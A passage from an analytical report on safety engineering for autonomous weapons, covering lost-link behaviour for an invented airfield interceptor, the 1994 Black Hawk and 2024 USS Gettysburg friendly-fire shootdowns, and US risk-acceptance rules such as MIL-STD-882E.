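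The same delay makes an abort seem to have failed. The command takes 4 seconds to reach the interceptor, and the picture of it turning away takes another 4.5 seconds to be registered and sent back. For those 8.5 seconds the supervisor still sees the interceptor flying towards the target, and may well press the button again. If a second press cancels the first, the attack resumes. Pressing the button again should therefore never reverse an abort, and the screen should show whether the abort has been sent, received by the interceptor or carried out.

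A link can also fail in only one direction. If video still arrives but commands do not get through, the supervisor can reasonably believe that the interceptor is under control. Only regular replies from the interceptor can show that it is still receiving commands.

A command can arrive in the right order and still be out of date, so numbering the messages, the earlier remedy for commands that arrive out of order, does not catch it. Suppose the supervisor authorises a launch just as the link drops, and the radio stores the message. The hostile drone turns away, and a rescue helicopter enters the area. Forty seconds later the link returns and the radio sends the stored authorisation. The launch software accepts it because it is the latest message in the sequence. To prevent this, each authorisation has to include the time of the picture the supervisor relied on, and the software has to reject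 the authorisation if that picture is too old.

### When an authorisation should expire

With a delayed link, it matters when the 8-second limit on the airfield's authorisations starts to run.

If the launcher is at the far end of the same link, the information behind an authorisation is already 4.5 seconds old when the authorisation arrives: 0.5 seconds for sensing, 1 for the downlink, 2 for the decision and 1 for the uplink. If the software starts counting the 8-second limit when the message arrives, it could launch on information that is 12.5 seconds old. If it counts from the time of the picture, it has 3.5 seconds left to launch.

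With six more seconds of delay, the authorisation would be 10.5 seconds old on arrival, so it would already have expired. The software should then block the launch and display the reason to the supervisor. That could leave the airfield undefended, but the supervisor would learn that the link had become too slow for this kind of decision. If the clock started on arrival, the same authorisation would appear valid.

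Information used for a launch keeps aging during the flight, and an expiry limit checked only before launch does not account for this. With an 8-second limit and a 12-second flight, an interceptor launched at the last permitted moment hits its target using information that is 20 seconds old. If the abort no longer works, the limit has to be short enough that the information is still acceptably recent at impact.

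The time limit on an authorisation should depend on how soon any of the facts behind it might change. An operator who authorises an attack on a bridge relies both on the bridge's location, which will be the same next month, and on who is on it, which may change within seconds, so the limit should be short. Software can detect some changes, such as a target leaving the permitted area, and cancel the authorisation. For changes it cannot recognise, such as a family taking shelter in a building, the only protections are a short time limit and another check by a person.

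### Responses to a lost link

In STPA, a lost link is better treated as a separate state than as a very long delay, because someone has to decide beforehand what the interceptor will do without further commands.

The interceptor must first recognise that it has lost the link. Control stations commonly send a short "heartbeat" message at regular intervals, so the interceptor can detect a lost link when the messages stop. Suppose the interceptor treats 3 seconds of silence as a lost link and then aborts, which takes 2 seconds. If the link fails in the last 5 seconds of the 12-second flight, it will be too late to abort, whatever the interceptor's instructions for a lost link. Waiting for only 1 second of silence would reduce this period to 3 seconds, but brief interference would then cause needless aborts.

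Designers usually consider four responses. The interceptor's flight is too short for two of them, but the airfield's patrol drones could use any of the four.

| Response | When it is reasonable | When it creates a hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Abort | The target may have changed, and the ground below is empty. | A hostile drone reaches the airfield (H2), or the interceptor falls on people (H3). |
| Hold and wait | The link is likely to return, and the battery is nearly full. | The drone runs out of power above people or circles in the path of another aircraft. |
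| Return | The route home is clear. | An armed drone crosses a busy runway, or jamming has also upset its navigation and it flies to the wrong place. |
| Continue against the selected target | The identification is certain, and the target is about to attack. | The target proves to be friendly, or a friendly aircraft has taken over its track (H1). |

Returning to base, which looks like the safest response to a lost link, depends on equipment that may also have failed. In August 2010 an unmanned US Navy Fire Scout helicopter lost its link during a test flight in Maryland. A software fault kept it from returning to base as it should have, and it flew on for about 23 miles and entered restricted airspace around Washington before its operators regained control. In September 2009 the operators of an armed Reaper lost control of it over Afghanistan, and a US Air Force fighter shot it down before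 it could leave the country.

Suppose the airfield launches 2,000 interceptors at what appear to be hostile drones and loses contact with 100 of them. In one of those 100 cases, the airfield learns after launch that the target is friendly. Interceptors that always continue after losing contact would destroy the friendly aircraft, while interceptors that always abort would spare it but let 99 hostile drones through. An airfield under attack might reasonably choose to continue if its identifications really are that reliable.

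There is less reason for a drone to continue without contact, and risk harming bystanders, when its target is a distant fuel depot. If it aborts, the attacker usually loses an opportunity and perhaps the drone, but nobody on the attacker's side is in immediate danger. Commanders still have a reason to prefer continuing, because an enemy who discovers that lost contact always stops an attack can protect its targets with jammers. A hazard analysis cannot settle this military argument, but it is why the weapon's buyers may reject the response that looks safest on paper.

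One fixed rule for every engagement is unlikely to be the best approach. The supervisor could instead decide what the interceptor should do if the link fails when authorising each launch, while the link still works and the information is current. At the airfield, the supervisor might order an interceptor to continue against a drone diving at the fuel store but to abort against one circling at a distance. A human would still make the choice, but the reasons for it can go out of date, as with any other authorisation.

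### The Pentagon's rule on lost communications

Under the 2012 edition of the Department of Defense's directive, semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms must be designed so that, if communications degrade or fail, the weapon "does not autonomously select and engage individual targets or specific target groups" unless an authorised human operator had already selected them.

The 2023 definition of a semi-autonomous weapon supports the same conclusion, because it excludes a weapon designed to choose new targets whenever it loses contact. The pending rewrite of the directive could change this.

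If a drone loses its link, the 2012 rule prohibits it only from finding something else to attack. It may abort, hold, return or continue against the selected target. The rule would have stopped a semi-autonomous drone from becoming the kind Kokhanovskyy describes, but it places no condition on what has happened to the target since the operator selected it.

Suppose an operator selects a military lorry, and the drone then loses contact. The drone breaks the rule against attacking targets the operator has not selected if the lorry drives into a tunnel and it attacks a different one instead. But the rule allows the drone to continue if the selected lorry stops beside a school bus, or if soldiers abandon it and civilians climb in. The rule restricts only which target the drone may attack, while the operator's decision also depended on the lorry's surroundings and on who was using it.

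A swapped track is harder to judge. If two lorries pass close together and the drone follows the wrong one, it attacks a target that nobody selected. But its designers could say that they built it to attack only the selected lorry and that it made a tracking error. Since the rule concerns design, an investigator would have to ask whether the designers had foreseen that tracks could merge and had made the drone break off the attack when that happened. Groups raise a similar problem. If an operator selects a convoy of six lorries and an ambulance joins it after the link fails, the software may treat the ambulance as part of the group unless it has a record of which six vehicles the operator meant.

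Another requirement in the directive partly fills the gap. A weapon must complete its engagement within the time and area that its commander and operator intended, and otherwise stop or get further input from the operator. A drone without a link cannot get that input, so it has to stop. This limits how long the drone can continue, but only if someone has set a time limit, and it does not help when the target's status changes within the permitted time and area. An interceptor could lose contact 1 second after launch, fly on for 11 seconds towards an aircraft that had just identified itself to the control room as friendly, and destroy it without breaking either requirement.

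## Misidentified aircraft in 1994 and 2024

A fast, reliable link does not help a supervisor who is wrong about which aircraft are in the sky. In April 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, and in December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy fighter over the Red Sea. In both cases, people made the final decision and mistook friendly aircraft for enemies, despite having radar, IFF and colleagues to ask.

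### The Black Hawks over Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, a US-led coalition protected Kurdish refugees by barring Iraqi aircraft from northern Iraq. On 14 April 1994, two F-15 fighters patrolling this no-fly zone shot down two Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people aboard. The weather was clear, and the crew of an AWACS, a radar aircraft that tracks and directs other aircraft, was controlling both the fighters and the helicopters.

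Investigators found more than 130 mistakes but no single cause. In *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident*, Leveson, Allen and Storey used the shootdown to try out STAMP.

The Black Hawks entered the zone first, landed at the town of Zakhu and took off again for Irbil, deep inside the zone. The F-15s entered about an hour later to check for hostile aircraft before other coalition aircraft came in. Almost everyone involved had told the F-15 pilots that no friendly helicopters would be there. Two minutes after the F-15s entered, the lead pilot's radar detected a low, slow-moving object.

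| Check by the lead pilot | Result | What explains it |
|---|---|---|
| IFF Mode 1, unencrypted | No valid reply | The helicopters were sending 42, the code for flights in Turkey, instead of 52, the code for the zone. |
| IFF Mode 4, encrypted | A valid reply for about one second, then none for four or five | Nobody has fully explained it. |
| Radio reports to the AWACS | At first "no radar contacts", then a radar return, with no warning that it might be friendly | The helicopters' signals had faded in the mountains, and the label marking them had left the screen. |
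| A pass to look at the aircraft | They looked like Hinds, a Russian type that Iraq flew | The Black Hawks carried extra fuel tanks, which none of the pilots' training pictures showed. |
| A request to his wingman to confirm | "Tally two" | The wingman later said he meant only that he saw two helicopters. |

The lead pilot queried Mode 1 once more, got no valid reply and fired. His wingman destroyed the other helicopter.

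The official investigators also attributed the Mode 4 failure to the helicopters' use of the wrong Mode 1 code, but an Air Force analysis found that Mode 4 should have worked whatever Mode 1 code they were using. The Army had supplied the pictures and taken them from the ground, so they were also poor preparation for fighter pilots, who see helicopters from above and at high speed.

### Four levels of control

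An analyst using STAMP asks what constraint each level of command should have enforced, and why it did not.

| Level | Constraint | Why it did not hold |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft and equipment | Weapons must not hit friendly aircraft. | The two types of aircraft were on different frequencies, and only the F-15s had the latest anti-jamming radios. |
| Pilots | They must know who is in the zone and follow the rules of engagement. | The F-15 pilots did not know about the helicopters, and the lead pilot did not wait for approval. |
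| AWACS crew, including an officer in charge of combat | They must prevent misidentification and friendly fire. | Their duties overlapped, and nobody warned the F-15 pilots. |
| Army and Air Force headquarters, and the task force commander above both | They must provide consistent procedures, compatible equipment and accurate flight information, and check what people actually do. | F-16 pilots received the helicopters' flight plans, but F-15 pilots did not. |

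Leveson and colleagues first say that the Air Force headquarters had only tactical control of the Army helicopters, but later say that it also had operational control.

The AWACS crew were working together for the first time. They had done only one of the two simulator sessions they were supposed to do, and that session used out-of-date maps and a list of friendly aircraft that did not include Black Hawks. Two experienced crew members had come to help them, but one was taking a break and the other was napping. When a surveillance officer noticed that the helicopter label was gone, he put an arrow on a senior colleague's screen to ask about it. The colleague did not respond, and the arrow disappeared by itself after 60 seconds.

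### How practice moved away from the rules

The rules required one AWACS controller to handle aircraft on their way to the zone and another to take over at the boundary. The controllers had stopped making this handover for helicopters. Leveson and colleagues think this was probably for efficiency, since the helicopters usually stayed near the boundary for a short time and two handovers seemed a waste. The shortcut worked until the Black Hawks flew deep into the zone. The first controller thought they were still near the edge. He had heard the code name of their destination but had not looked it up.

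Other departures from the rules had official approval. Fighters were supposed to sweep the zone before any allied aircraft entered, but the helicopters flew to Zakhu so often that they had an exemption, and nobody told the F-15 pilots about it. Officers had also told the task force commander that the helicopters were safer staying on the outer frequency because they lacked the new radios. That could help only if F-15 pilots knew to switch to the older radio mode when calling a Black Hawk, but their orders did not list Black Hawks among the aircraft that needed it.

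The commander had little reason to suspect a problem, because the operation had gone more than three years without an accident. He often flew as a passenger on the helicopters and attended F-16 briefings, where he saw the helicopters' flight plans. He assumed that every squadron received them, but the head of that F-16 squadron had obtained them on his own initiative. Six months before the shootdown, helicopter pilots had complained that fighters kept locking radar onto them, but the pilots got their new radios only after the shootdown.

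The lead pilot was not short of time, since even a real Hind would have been little threat to an F-15. The rules of engagement were meant to slow things down. They required him to report an unidentified aircraft to the officer in charge of combat aboard the AWACS and wait for approval. He did neither, so the officer could not veto the engagement. A question from the pilot might also have reached the one controller who knew that Black Hawks were somewhere in the zone, though nobody can be sure it would have saved the helicopters.

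His reasons are uncertain. The task force commander suspected that he wanted to shoot first because F-16s were about to arrive. The F-15 pilots were under investigation for negligent homicide when they testified, and their accounts changed within a week. The lead pilot had also forgotten to switch on the tape that would have recorded what he saw.

Analysts who know the outcome can find a flaw at every level, and the STAMP analysis does not rank the 130 mistakes. But it shows that punishing the pilots would not have given the next F-15 crew the helicopters' flight plans.

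### The *Gettysburg*

In December 2024 the *Gettysburg* was responsible for air defence in the group of ships around the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman*. On the night of 21 December, the carrier's aircraft attacked the Houthis in Yemen, who responded with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the crew expected. Commanders switched some jets from the strike to defending the ships. At about 11.25 pm Greenwich time, when it was already 22 December in the Red Sea, the *Gettysburg* fired at two of these jets as they came back to land.

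Nobody died, but one missile destroyed an F/A-18 that had been refuelling other aircraft. Its two crew members had already ejected. The other missile missed a second F/A-18 by about 100 feet, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025).

The Navy released its 152-page investigation a year later, with large parts blacked out. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists as causes too little joint training, poor cohesion in the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" (the Navy's term for subordinates insisting that a superior is wrong) on the cruiser. It does not mention the equipment, and the evidence about that comes from passages that journalists quoted.

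| Source of information | Condition that night |
|---|---|
| IFF | It failed intermittently, showed stale data and did not always match replies to the radar tracks that ships and aircraft share. |
| Link 16, the network on which aircraft report their positions | Performance had been poor for weeks. It was down from about 6 pm until just after 9 pm. |
| The ship's main radar | The crew had reduced its coverage so that a helicopter could land, until shortly before the engagements. |
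| A radar aircraft overhead | Its radar was also malfunctioning. |
| The plan for the night | The cruiser's crew had not helped to write it and did not understand when the jets would return. |

The IFF details come from TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, and the outage times come from Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failure contributed, which is hard to reconcile with its account of the faulty IFF.

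A new shift had just taken over in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew fight the ship. Its members did not know about the IFF fault, according to The Washington Times (2025). Air Force Times adds that they believed every friendly aircraft had landed. The jets appeared on their screens as "unknown", and the team took them for anti-ship missiles. That conclusion would have been reasonable if all the friendly aircraft had landed and the IFF had been working, but neither was true.

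The investigators found that "multiple data points" should have shown the jets to be friendly. The captain knew that jets from the strike had joined the air defence. The change had surprised him, and he had called his superiors to object.

### Who could have stopped it

The published accounts do not give the number of seconds the captain had between seeing the tracks and firing. But the investigators judged that people across the group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. They called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", and thought that his team should have challenged him and that the admiral in charge of the group should have stopped the second shot.

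A military lawyer on the carrier was among the first to notice the mistake, seeing friendly symbols at 11.25 pm on what the group had taken for an enemy missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the battle watch captain, the officer supervising the fight for the admiral's staff, did not order anyone to hold fire. However, both missiles had left the cruiser by 11.26, so an order to prevent the second launch would have had to get through in about a minute. TWZ reports that the crew either ignored calls to cease fire or did not hear them.

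The strike group had not practised enough. In the 45 days before the shootdown, the *Gettysburg* had spent only seven with the group, and a shortage of tankers had cut a ten-day exercise to two days. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that the investigators also found the crew too ready to rely on the ship's technology. But the crew could not have corrected for a fault they did not know about, and those who did know had not properly reported it.

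Afterwards the Navy spent more than $55 million correcting the ship's Aegis combat system, and found the IFF problem on other ships. Those ships are not known to have shot down friendly aircraft, so the fault alone does not explain what happened. USS *Vincennes* was using an earlier version of Aegis when it shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The system's recordings showed the airliner climbing, although men in the combat information centre had reported it descending towards them.

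### What silence is worth

Degraded sensing undermines the usual model of a human controller, because how a supervisor interprets feedback depends on whether they believe the sensor is working. If the display shows only aircraft and not the sensor's condition, the supervisor cannot use it to correct a mistaken belief.

IFF is especially prone to this, because it can identify a friend but not an enemy. The absence of a reply becomes evidence of hostility only if friendly aircraft nearly always reply. The chance that a silent aircraft is hostile is:

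P(hostile, given silence) = h ÷ (h + f × s)

Here h is the share of approaching aircraft that are hostile, f is the share that are friendly, and s is the chance that a friendly aircraft appears silent. The formula assumes that hostile aircraft never send a valid reply.

Suppose every friendly aircraft at the invented airfield carries a radio identifier. Of 100 approaching aircraft, 90 are friendly and 10 are hostile drones. While the airfield's receiver works, 2 percent of the friendly aircraft appear silent, so the chance that a silent aircraft is hostile is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02), or 85 percent. If a receiver fault causes half of the friendly replies to be lost, the chance drops to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), or 18 percent. The supervisor's screen shows the same thing in both cases, an aircraft that has not replied.

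Repeating a query does not necessarily make an identification more reliable, because the attempts can all fail for the same reason. The lead F-15 pilot queried Mode 1 three times. If each query had an independent 2 percent chance of missing a friendly reply, three misses in a row would happen 8 times in a million, and he could have been almost certain that the aircraft was not friendly. But the helicopters had the wrong Mode 1 code set, so every query was bound to fail. The valid Mode 4 reply, which lasted one second, arguably deserved more weight than all the missing replies, because mountains can block a friendly signal but an Iraqi helicopter should not have been able to send an encrypted American one.

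Several displays can also show the same error if they share a source. A data link sent the AWACS crew's picture to commanders on the ground, so when the crew removed the helicopter label, it disappeared from the ground display too, and a commander comparing the two would have seen no discrepancy. The senior director said the crew had removed the label to avoid sending out an inaccurate position.

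Another weakness of the AWACS display was that after the radar lost the helicopters, the computer kept moving their tracks at the last known speed and direction. The crew therefore saw calculated positions where they were used to seeing measured ones.

### Requirements for a degraded picture

These failures suggest requirements for any display that a supervisor uses to authorise force.

| Problem | Requirement | At the airfield |
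|---|---|---|
| Old or calculated data look current. | Show the age and source of each item, and mark positions that are only estimates. | When the radar loses a track, the symbol becomes hollow and keeps its last identification, with the time. |
| Silence looks like hostility. | Distinguish "no reply" from "not queried" and "receiver faulty". | The software may not turn "unknown" into "hostile" because a reply is missing. |
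| Displays repeat one source. | Group the evidence by sensor. | The picture and the classifier's label count as one item, because both come from the camera. |
| Nobody knows that a sensor has degraded. | Compare its results with something known. | The software warns the supervisor if scheduled friendly flights stop replying. |
| A new shift inherits a hidden fault. | Make known faults part of the handover. | The incoming supervisor must confirm the list before the launcher can be armed. |

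To meet the fourth requirement, a check has to cover the whole path from the aircraft to the screen. The *Gettysburg*'s IFF failed intermittently, partly because of a fault in matching replies to tracks. A receiver could therefore pass a self-test while a friendly aircraft was still marked "unknown".

A warning also has to change what the supervisor may do. Suppose the base commander allows a launch only if the aircraft is at least 80 percent likely to be hostile. If a working receiver picks up no signal from the aircraft, the probability that it is hostile is 85 percent, which is enough to allow a launch. That probability falls to 18 percent if the receiver has degraded, and the software should then block the launch until the supervisor has other evidence.

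The supervisor could call the operations office to check whether a silent aircraft is a scheduled friendly flight. Suppose the office's schedule omits one in 20 friendly flights, and these omissions are unrelated to the receiver. With the faulty receiver, 45 friendly aircraft and 10 hostile drones appear silent among 100 approaching aircraft. On average, 2.25 of the 45 friendly aircraft will also be missing from the schedule, as will all 10 drones. If the office has no record of a silent aircraft, the chance that it is hostile is therefore 10 ÷ 12.25, or 82 percent, and the supervisor may authorise the launch.

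The software can narrow this authority automatically as soon as it detects a fault, but only a person should be able to widen it again. The rule is risky because the call takes 30 seconds and a hostile drone may arrive sooner. An enemy who learned of the rule might also jam the receiver to slow the defenders down. The F-15 pilots could have waited at almost no risk, but the captain of the *Gettysburg* was expecting missiles that could kill his crew. The commander has to decide in advance what evidence is enough in such cases, for example by allowing an immediate launch only at an aircraft that is diving at the airfield.

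Many more people can be given the authority to stop a launch than the authority to fire. At the airfield, anyone who sees a friendly symbol on a target could be allowed to halt all launches for 20 seconds without first proving to the supervisor that the target is friendly. False alarms would somewhat reduce protection, but the rule would let someone like the lawyer on the *Truman*, who had the right information but no part in the decision, prevent the next launch.

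### CNA's case for looking beyond the trigger

Many of these requirements apply long before anyone fires. CNA (2018), an American research organisation that analyses military operations, made the broader argument that diplomats at the United Nations should focus on whether autonomous weapons hit the wrong people, and on every stage at which someone could prevent it. For the previous four years, the diplomats had discussed these weapons largely in terms of human control, especially over the final decision to attack.

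CNA concludes from recent American wars that having a person decide whether to fire does not guarantee a good result. People made the engagement decisions in both Afghanistan and the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan, and friendly fire accounted for 19 of 109 US casualties (17 percent) in the invasion of Iraq.

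In February 2010, a drone crew watched a group of vehicles in Uruzgan province for about three and a half hours. Image analysts reported seeing children, but they could speak only to the drone crew, and their report never reached the soldiers on the ground who had to decide whether to attack. Helicopters attacked, causing 23 civilian casualties, even though the soldiers had plenty of time and there was a human in the loop.

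CNA found that drone strikes in Afghanistan led to civilian casualty incidents at ten times the rate of strikes by crewed aircraft, even though drones had excellent cameras and precise weapons. It attributed the difference to the same weakness, complicated chains of command and poor information sharing. CNA limits this finding to one period and one set of conditions.

CNA's positive evidence comes from Afghanistan, where the international force changed how it planned operations after 2009. Planners studied normal civilian life in an area beforehand so that troops would be less likely to mistake it for a threat. They also placed snipers in advance to reduce the need for bombs and artillery. Civilian casualties from the force's operations fell, with no apparent loss of effectiveness and no increase in its own casualties. CNA thinks the changes worked largely because they left soldiers with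 fewer decisions to make in the heat of the moment.

CNA applies the idea to the Patriot that shot down an F/A-18 in 2003. Commanders could have set up safe return corridors, and operators could have used a radar aircraft's report that the jet was friendly. The idea fits the Black Hawk shootdown even better, because the F-15 pilots would have known before takeoff to expect the helicopters if one more squadron had received their flight plans.

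CNA's figures count the mistakes people made but leave out the wrongful attacks they refused to carry out. Without that number, nobody can say how much the final decision contributes. The fall in casualties after 2009 doesn't settle this either, because the force changed its guidance, training and tactics together, and people still made the final decision to fire throughout. The results support giving people better information and fewer hurried choices, but they do not show what would happen if a machine took over. CNA calls human judgement essential and would spread it across the whole process.

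### The reply: the last decision still matters

The International Committee of the Red Cross also wants human control during development and when someone activates a weapon. But CNA reports that the committee thinks the law of war will probably still require human control over the last step, by a person who either fires or can call off the attack.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, makes the case from his own mistake during a long battle in the Afghan mountains in August 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was approaching, and his snipers and a machine-gun team both reported movement. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong place, wounding two Rangers.

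Ramos thinks software might have helped by flagging contradictions in the reports. He would still leave the decision to a person, because a soldier in close combat has to work out what people intend. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and he thinks a computer that matches patterns of pixels cannot tell which.

His story supports CNA's position at least as much as his own. He had good people, several sources and full authority, but the sources agreed on something false. The clear benefit of his presence came afterwards, when he immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

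Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work where there is less clutter, such as at high altitude or over the open ocean. The *Gettysburg* was at sea, firing at aircraft. The crew found the jets easily, but the lack of clutter did not help them determine whose they were. A machine that relied on the same IFF would have had the same problem.

The strongest argument for leaving the final decision to a human is that some information arrives late and in a form nobody planned for. In Uruzgan, the helicopter pilots stopped firing after they saw people running in brightly coloured clothes and guessed that they were women. They stopped too late for many of the victims, but no earlier safeguard had stopped the attack. "Stop shooting at us" was similar information, and a person could understand it immediately, provided that someone with authority was listening.

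The *Gettysburg*'s crew also targeted a third F/A-18 that night but did not fire. News reports on the investigation do not explain why. If someone in the combat information centre recognised the aircraft, the incident would be direct evidence of what a human operator can contribute, but the jet may just have been lucky enough to land or fly out of reach first.

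## How US and British rules turn analysis into approval

A hazard analysis prevents accidents only if someone acts on it by changing the weapon's design, restricting its use or refusing to field it. At the invented airfield, for example, the analysts want the launch software to cancel an authorisation when two tracks merge, so that an authorisation meant for a hostile drone cannot transfer to a rescue helicopter. Officials still have to decide whether that is enough, who may accept the remaining risk, and what testing has to come first.

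American programmes make these decisions under MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's 2012 standard for system safety. British programmes rely on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### Severity and probability

Under the American standard, engineers rate each hazard by how severe its consequences would be and how likely they are to occur during the system's life. "Catastrophic" outcomes include a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. "Critical" covers a permanent partial disability, or injuries that put three or more people in hospital. Lesser injuries are "marginal" or "negligible". The two ratings together give a level of risk. The standard suggests the probability ranges below.

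| Probability over the system's life | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (at least 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (less than 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

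The level of risk determines who may accept it. Under the acquisition rules that go with the standard, a programme manager can accept a medium or low risk. A more senior executive must accept a serious one, and the armed service's top buying official must accept a high one. Representatives of the weapon's users must also agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk.

Suppose the airfield expects 500 interceptions over the launcher's life, and the drone's track number passes to a friendly aircraft in one of every 2,000 interceptions. The expected number of such swaps is 0.25, so the chance of at least one is about 22 percent. The hazard is rated catastrophic and frequent, which makes the risk high. If the new software misses only one merger in 100, the chance falls to about 0.25 percent, but the risk is still high. Adding the 8-second limit on authorisations might stop nine in ten of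 the remaining cases, which would reduce the chance to about 0.025 percent and the risk to serious.

A hazard that can kill never rates below medium unless the engineers eliminate it. But the matrix covers only half of the airfield's problem, because the standard deals with unintended harm. Officials would normally treat a hostile drone that gets through as a performance shortfall and assess it separately.

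The example also depends on a guess that the software will miss one merger in 100. The standard provides a separate method for software because engineers can rarely estimate the probability of a software failure from past experience.

### Five categories of software control

Engineers place each software function in one of five categories by how much control it has over hazardous equipment. They combine the category with the severity of the hazard to get a criticality index, which sets the minimum amount of analysis and testing, or "level of rigour". The table gives each category's index for a hazard that could kill.

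| Category | What the software does | Index | Minimum work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Controls the equipment with no possibility of a planned, safe intervention | 1 | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth |
| Semi-autonomous | Controls the equipment but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to detect the problem and intervene | 1 | The same |
| Redundant fault-tolerant | Issues commands that a controller must complete, with redundant, independent safeguards for each hazardous condition | 2 | As above, without analysis of the code |
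| Influential | Supplies information for decisions, but nobody has to act on it to prevent an accident | 3 | Analyse requirements and architecture; test safety in depth |
| No safety impact | Has no control over hazardous equipment and supplies no safety information | 5 | None, once engineers have confirmed this |

The airfield's launch function is semi-autonomous at best, because the original design has no independent safeguard when two tracks merge. The software's supplier might argue for the redundant fault-tolerant category because the software cannot launch until the supervisor completes the command, but that command is not an independent safeguard when tracks merge. Engineers therefore have to analyse the function's code. If they leave the required work unfinished, they must record the software's contribution to the risk as high.

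Software belongs in the semi-autonomous category only if a safeguard has time to act. If the delay on the airfield's link grows by six seconds, an abort comes too late to respond to any change after launch, and the same software counts as autonomous under the standard. The same is true if the target is only three seconds away. Engineers usually assign the category during design, but jamming and distance vary from one engagement to the next, so they should base it on the worst conditions in which the airfield will allow a launch.

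A safeguard must also be independent. A supervisor who looks at the same camera picture as the classifier is a poor safeguard, however much time they have, and a call to the operations office is better because the office has its own schedule.

Autonomous and semi-autonomous software require the same work when the hazard could kill. The requirements differ for critical hazards, for which semi-autonomous software has an index of 2 and does not require code analysis. Code analysis is also of limited use for a learned classifier, because most of the classifier's errors come from its training data and the numbers it has learned.

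The Pentagon's weapon definitions give "semi-autonomous" a different meaning from the safety standard's, based on who selects the target. A fire-and-forget missile can be a semi-autonomous weapon because an operator selected its target, but the safety standard classes its guidance software as autonomous because nobody can intervene after launch. An official who reads "semi-autonomous" in a safety report should check which meaning the engineers used.

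### Replacing probability with the strength of the remedy

A thesis from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposes replacing probability in the risk matrix with the effectiveness of the mitigations. Officials would still rate the severity of a wrongful launch, but they would then assess how well the design prevents or controls each scenario that could lead to it. This suits STPA, which produces scenarios without probabilities.

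A note in the manual telling supervisors to watch for merging tracks would be a weak mitigation for the track swap, because it depends on someone noticing a swap that the screen does not show. An alarm would be stronger. Cancelling the authorisation automatically would be stronger still, and launching only at objects that the radar can separate from their neighbours would remove much of the problem. Under MIL-STD-882E, engineers should already prefer remedies in roughly this order, with design changes first and procedures and training last. The thesis would make the strength of the remedy part of the risk rating.

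This replaces an unknown figure with a judgement that engineers can at least inspect, but the supplier has a reason to be generous. An alarm might earn a good rating yet do little for a supervisor who hears forty an hour. Two mitigations that depend on the radar could also count as separate protections, even though one radar fault would defeat both.

Removing probability also has a drawback. Suppose that two fatal scenarios have equally weak mitigations, but one could arise every week and the other once in a century. If the airfield could afford to fix only one, almost any official would choose the weekly one, but the revised matrix would rank them equally. A rough estimate of how often the dangerous circumstances occur, such as the number of helicopter flights near the airfield, would help without requiring anyone to invent an error rate for the software.

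### Precepts for unmanned systems and the joint safety review

General standards do not specify what makes an unmanned weapon safe. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) adds 36 precepts for managing, operating and designing such systems. It updates a 2007 guide, under which an unmanned system should obey only valid commands from an authorised controller and give that controller enough information to operate it safely. Under the 2007 guide, an authorised controller should also be able to abort an operation and return the system to a safe state, where possible.

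The 2021 guide distinguishes a "command entity" from a "control entity". A command entity is a human with the authority to command the system, who can authorise someone or something else to control it and can withdraw or transfer that authorisation. A control entity can be a human or software, and a commander may decide which to use. The guide uses "operator" only for a human control entity.

A person must therefore hold command, but does not have to be the one who intervenes. At the airfield, a program that watched for merging tracks and cancelled authorisations could be a control entity, and it might be faster and more reliable than the supervisor. But the statement "a control entity can intervene" in a safety report would not establish that a human could.

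The precepts are recommendations. The Department of Defense advises programmes to record any departure from them and the engineering reason for it, and advises the official responsible for accepting the risk to review and approve the resulting risk. A supplier could leave out an abort command if that official found the reason convincing.

Weapons that more than one service might use in joint operations also need a joint weapons safety review. Hall (2017), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*, describes how this review worked when he was an autonomy analyst for the Joint Staff. Reviewers looked at everything needed for safe storage, handling, transport and use throughout the weapon's life. They began while officials were still comparing possible solutions, and the initial assurance was supposed to be complete before engineers started detailed development. Lawyers reviewed the intended purchase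 separately.

An early review can change a design while changes are still easy to make. But it may come too early to catch the track swap, because that fault lies in how the radar and launch software work together, and a programme may not have built either by then. Hall also expects later reviews through production and service. He thinks the existing practice is sound and will need only minor modification for autonomous weapons. That seems optimistic, given how much of the review concerns matters such as storage and transport. In August 2025 the Pentagon ordered an end to the requirements process in which he placed the review, so the timing may have changed.

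### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's autonomy directive adds requirements for senior review and realistic testing. If an autonomous weapon needs senior review, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for research must also approve it before development, and the under secretary for acquisition must also approve it before fielding.

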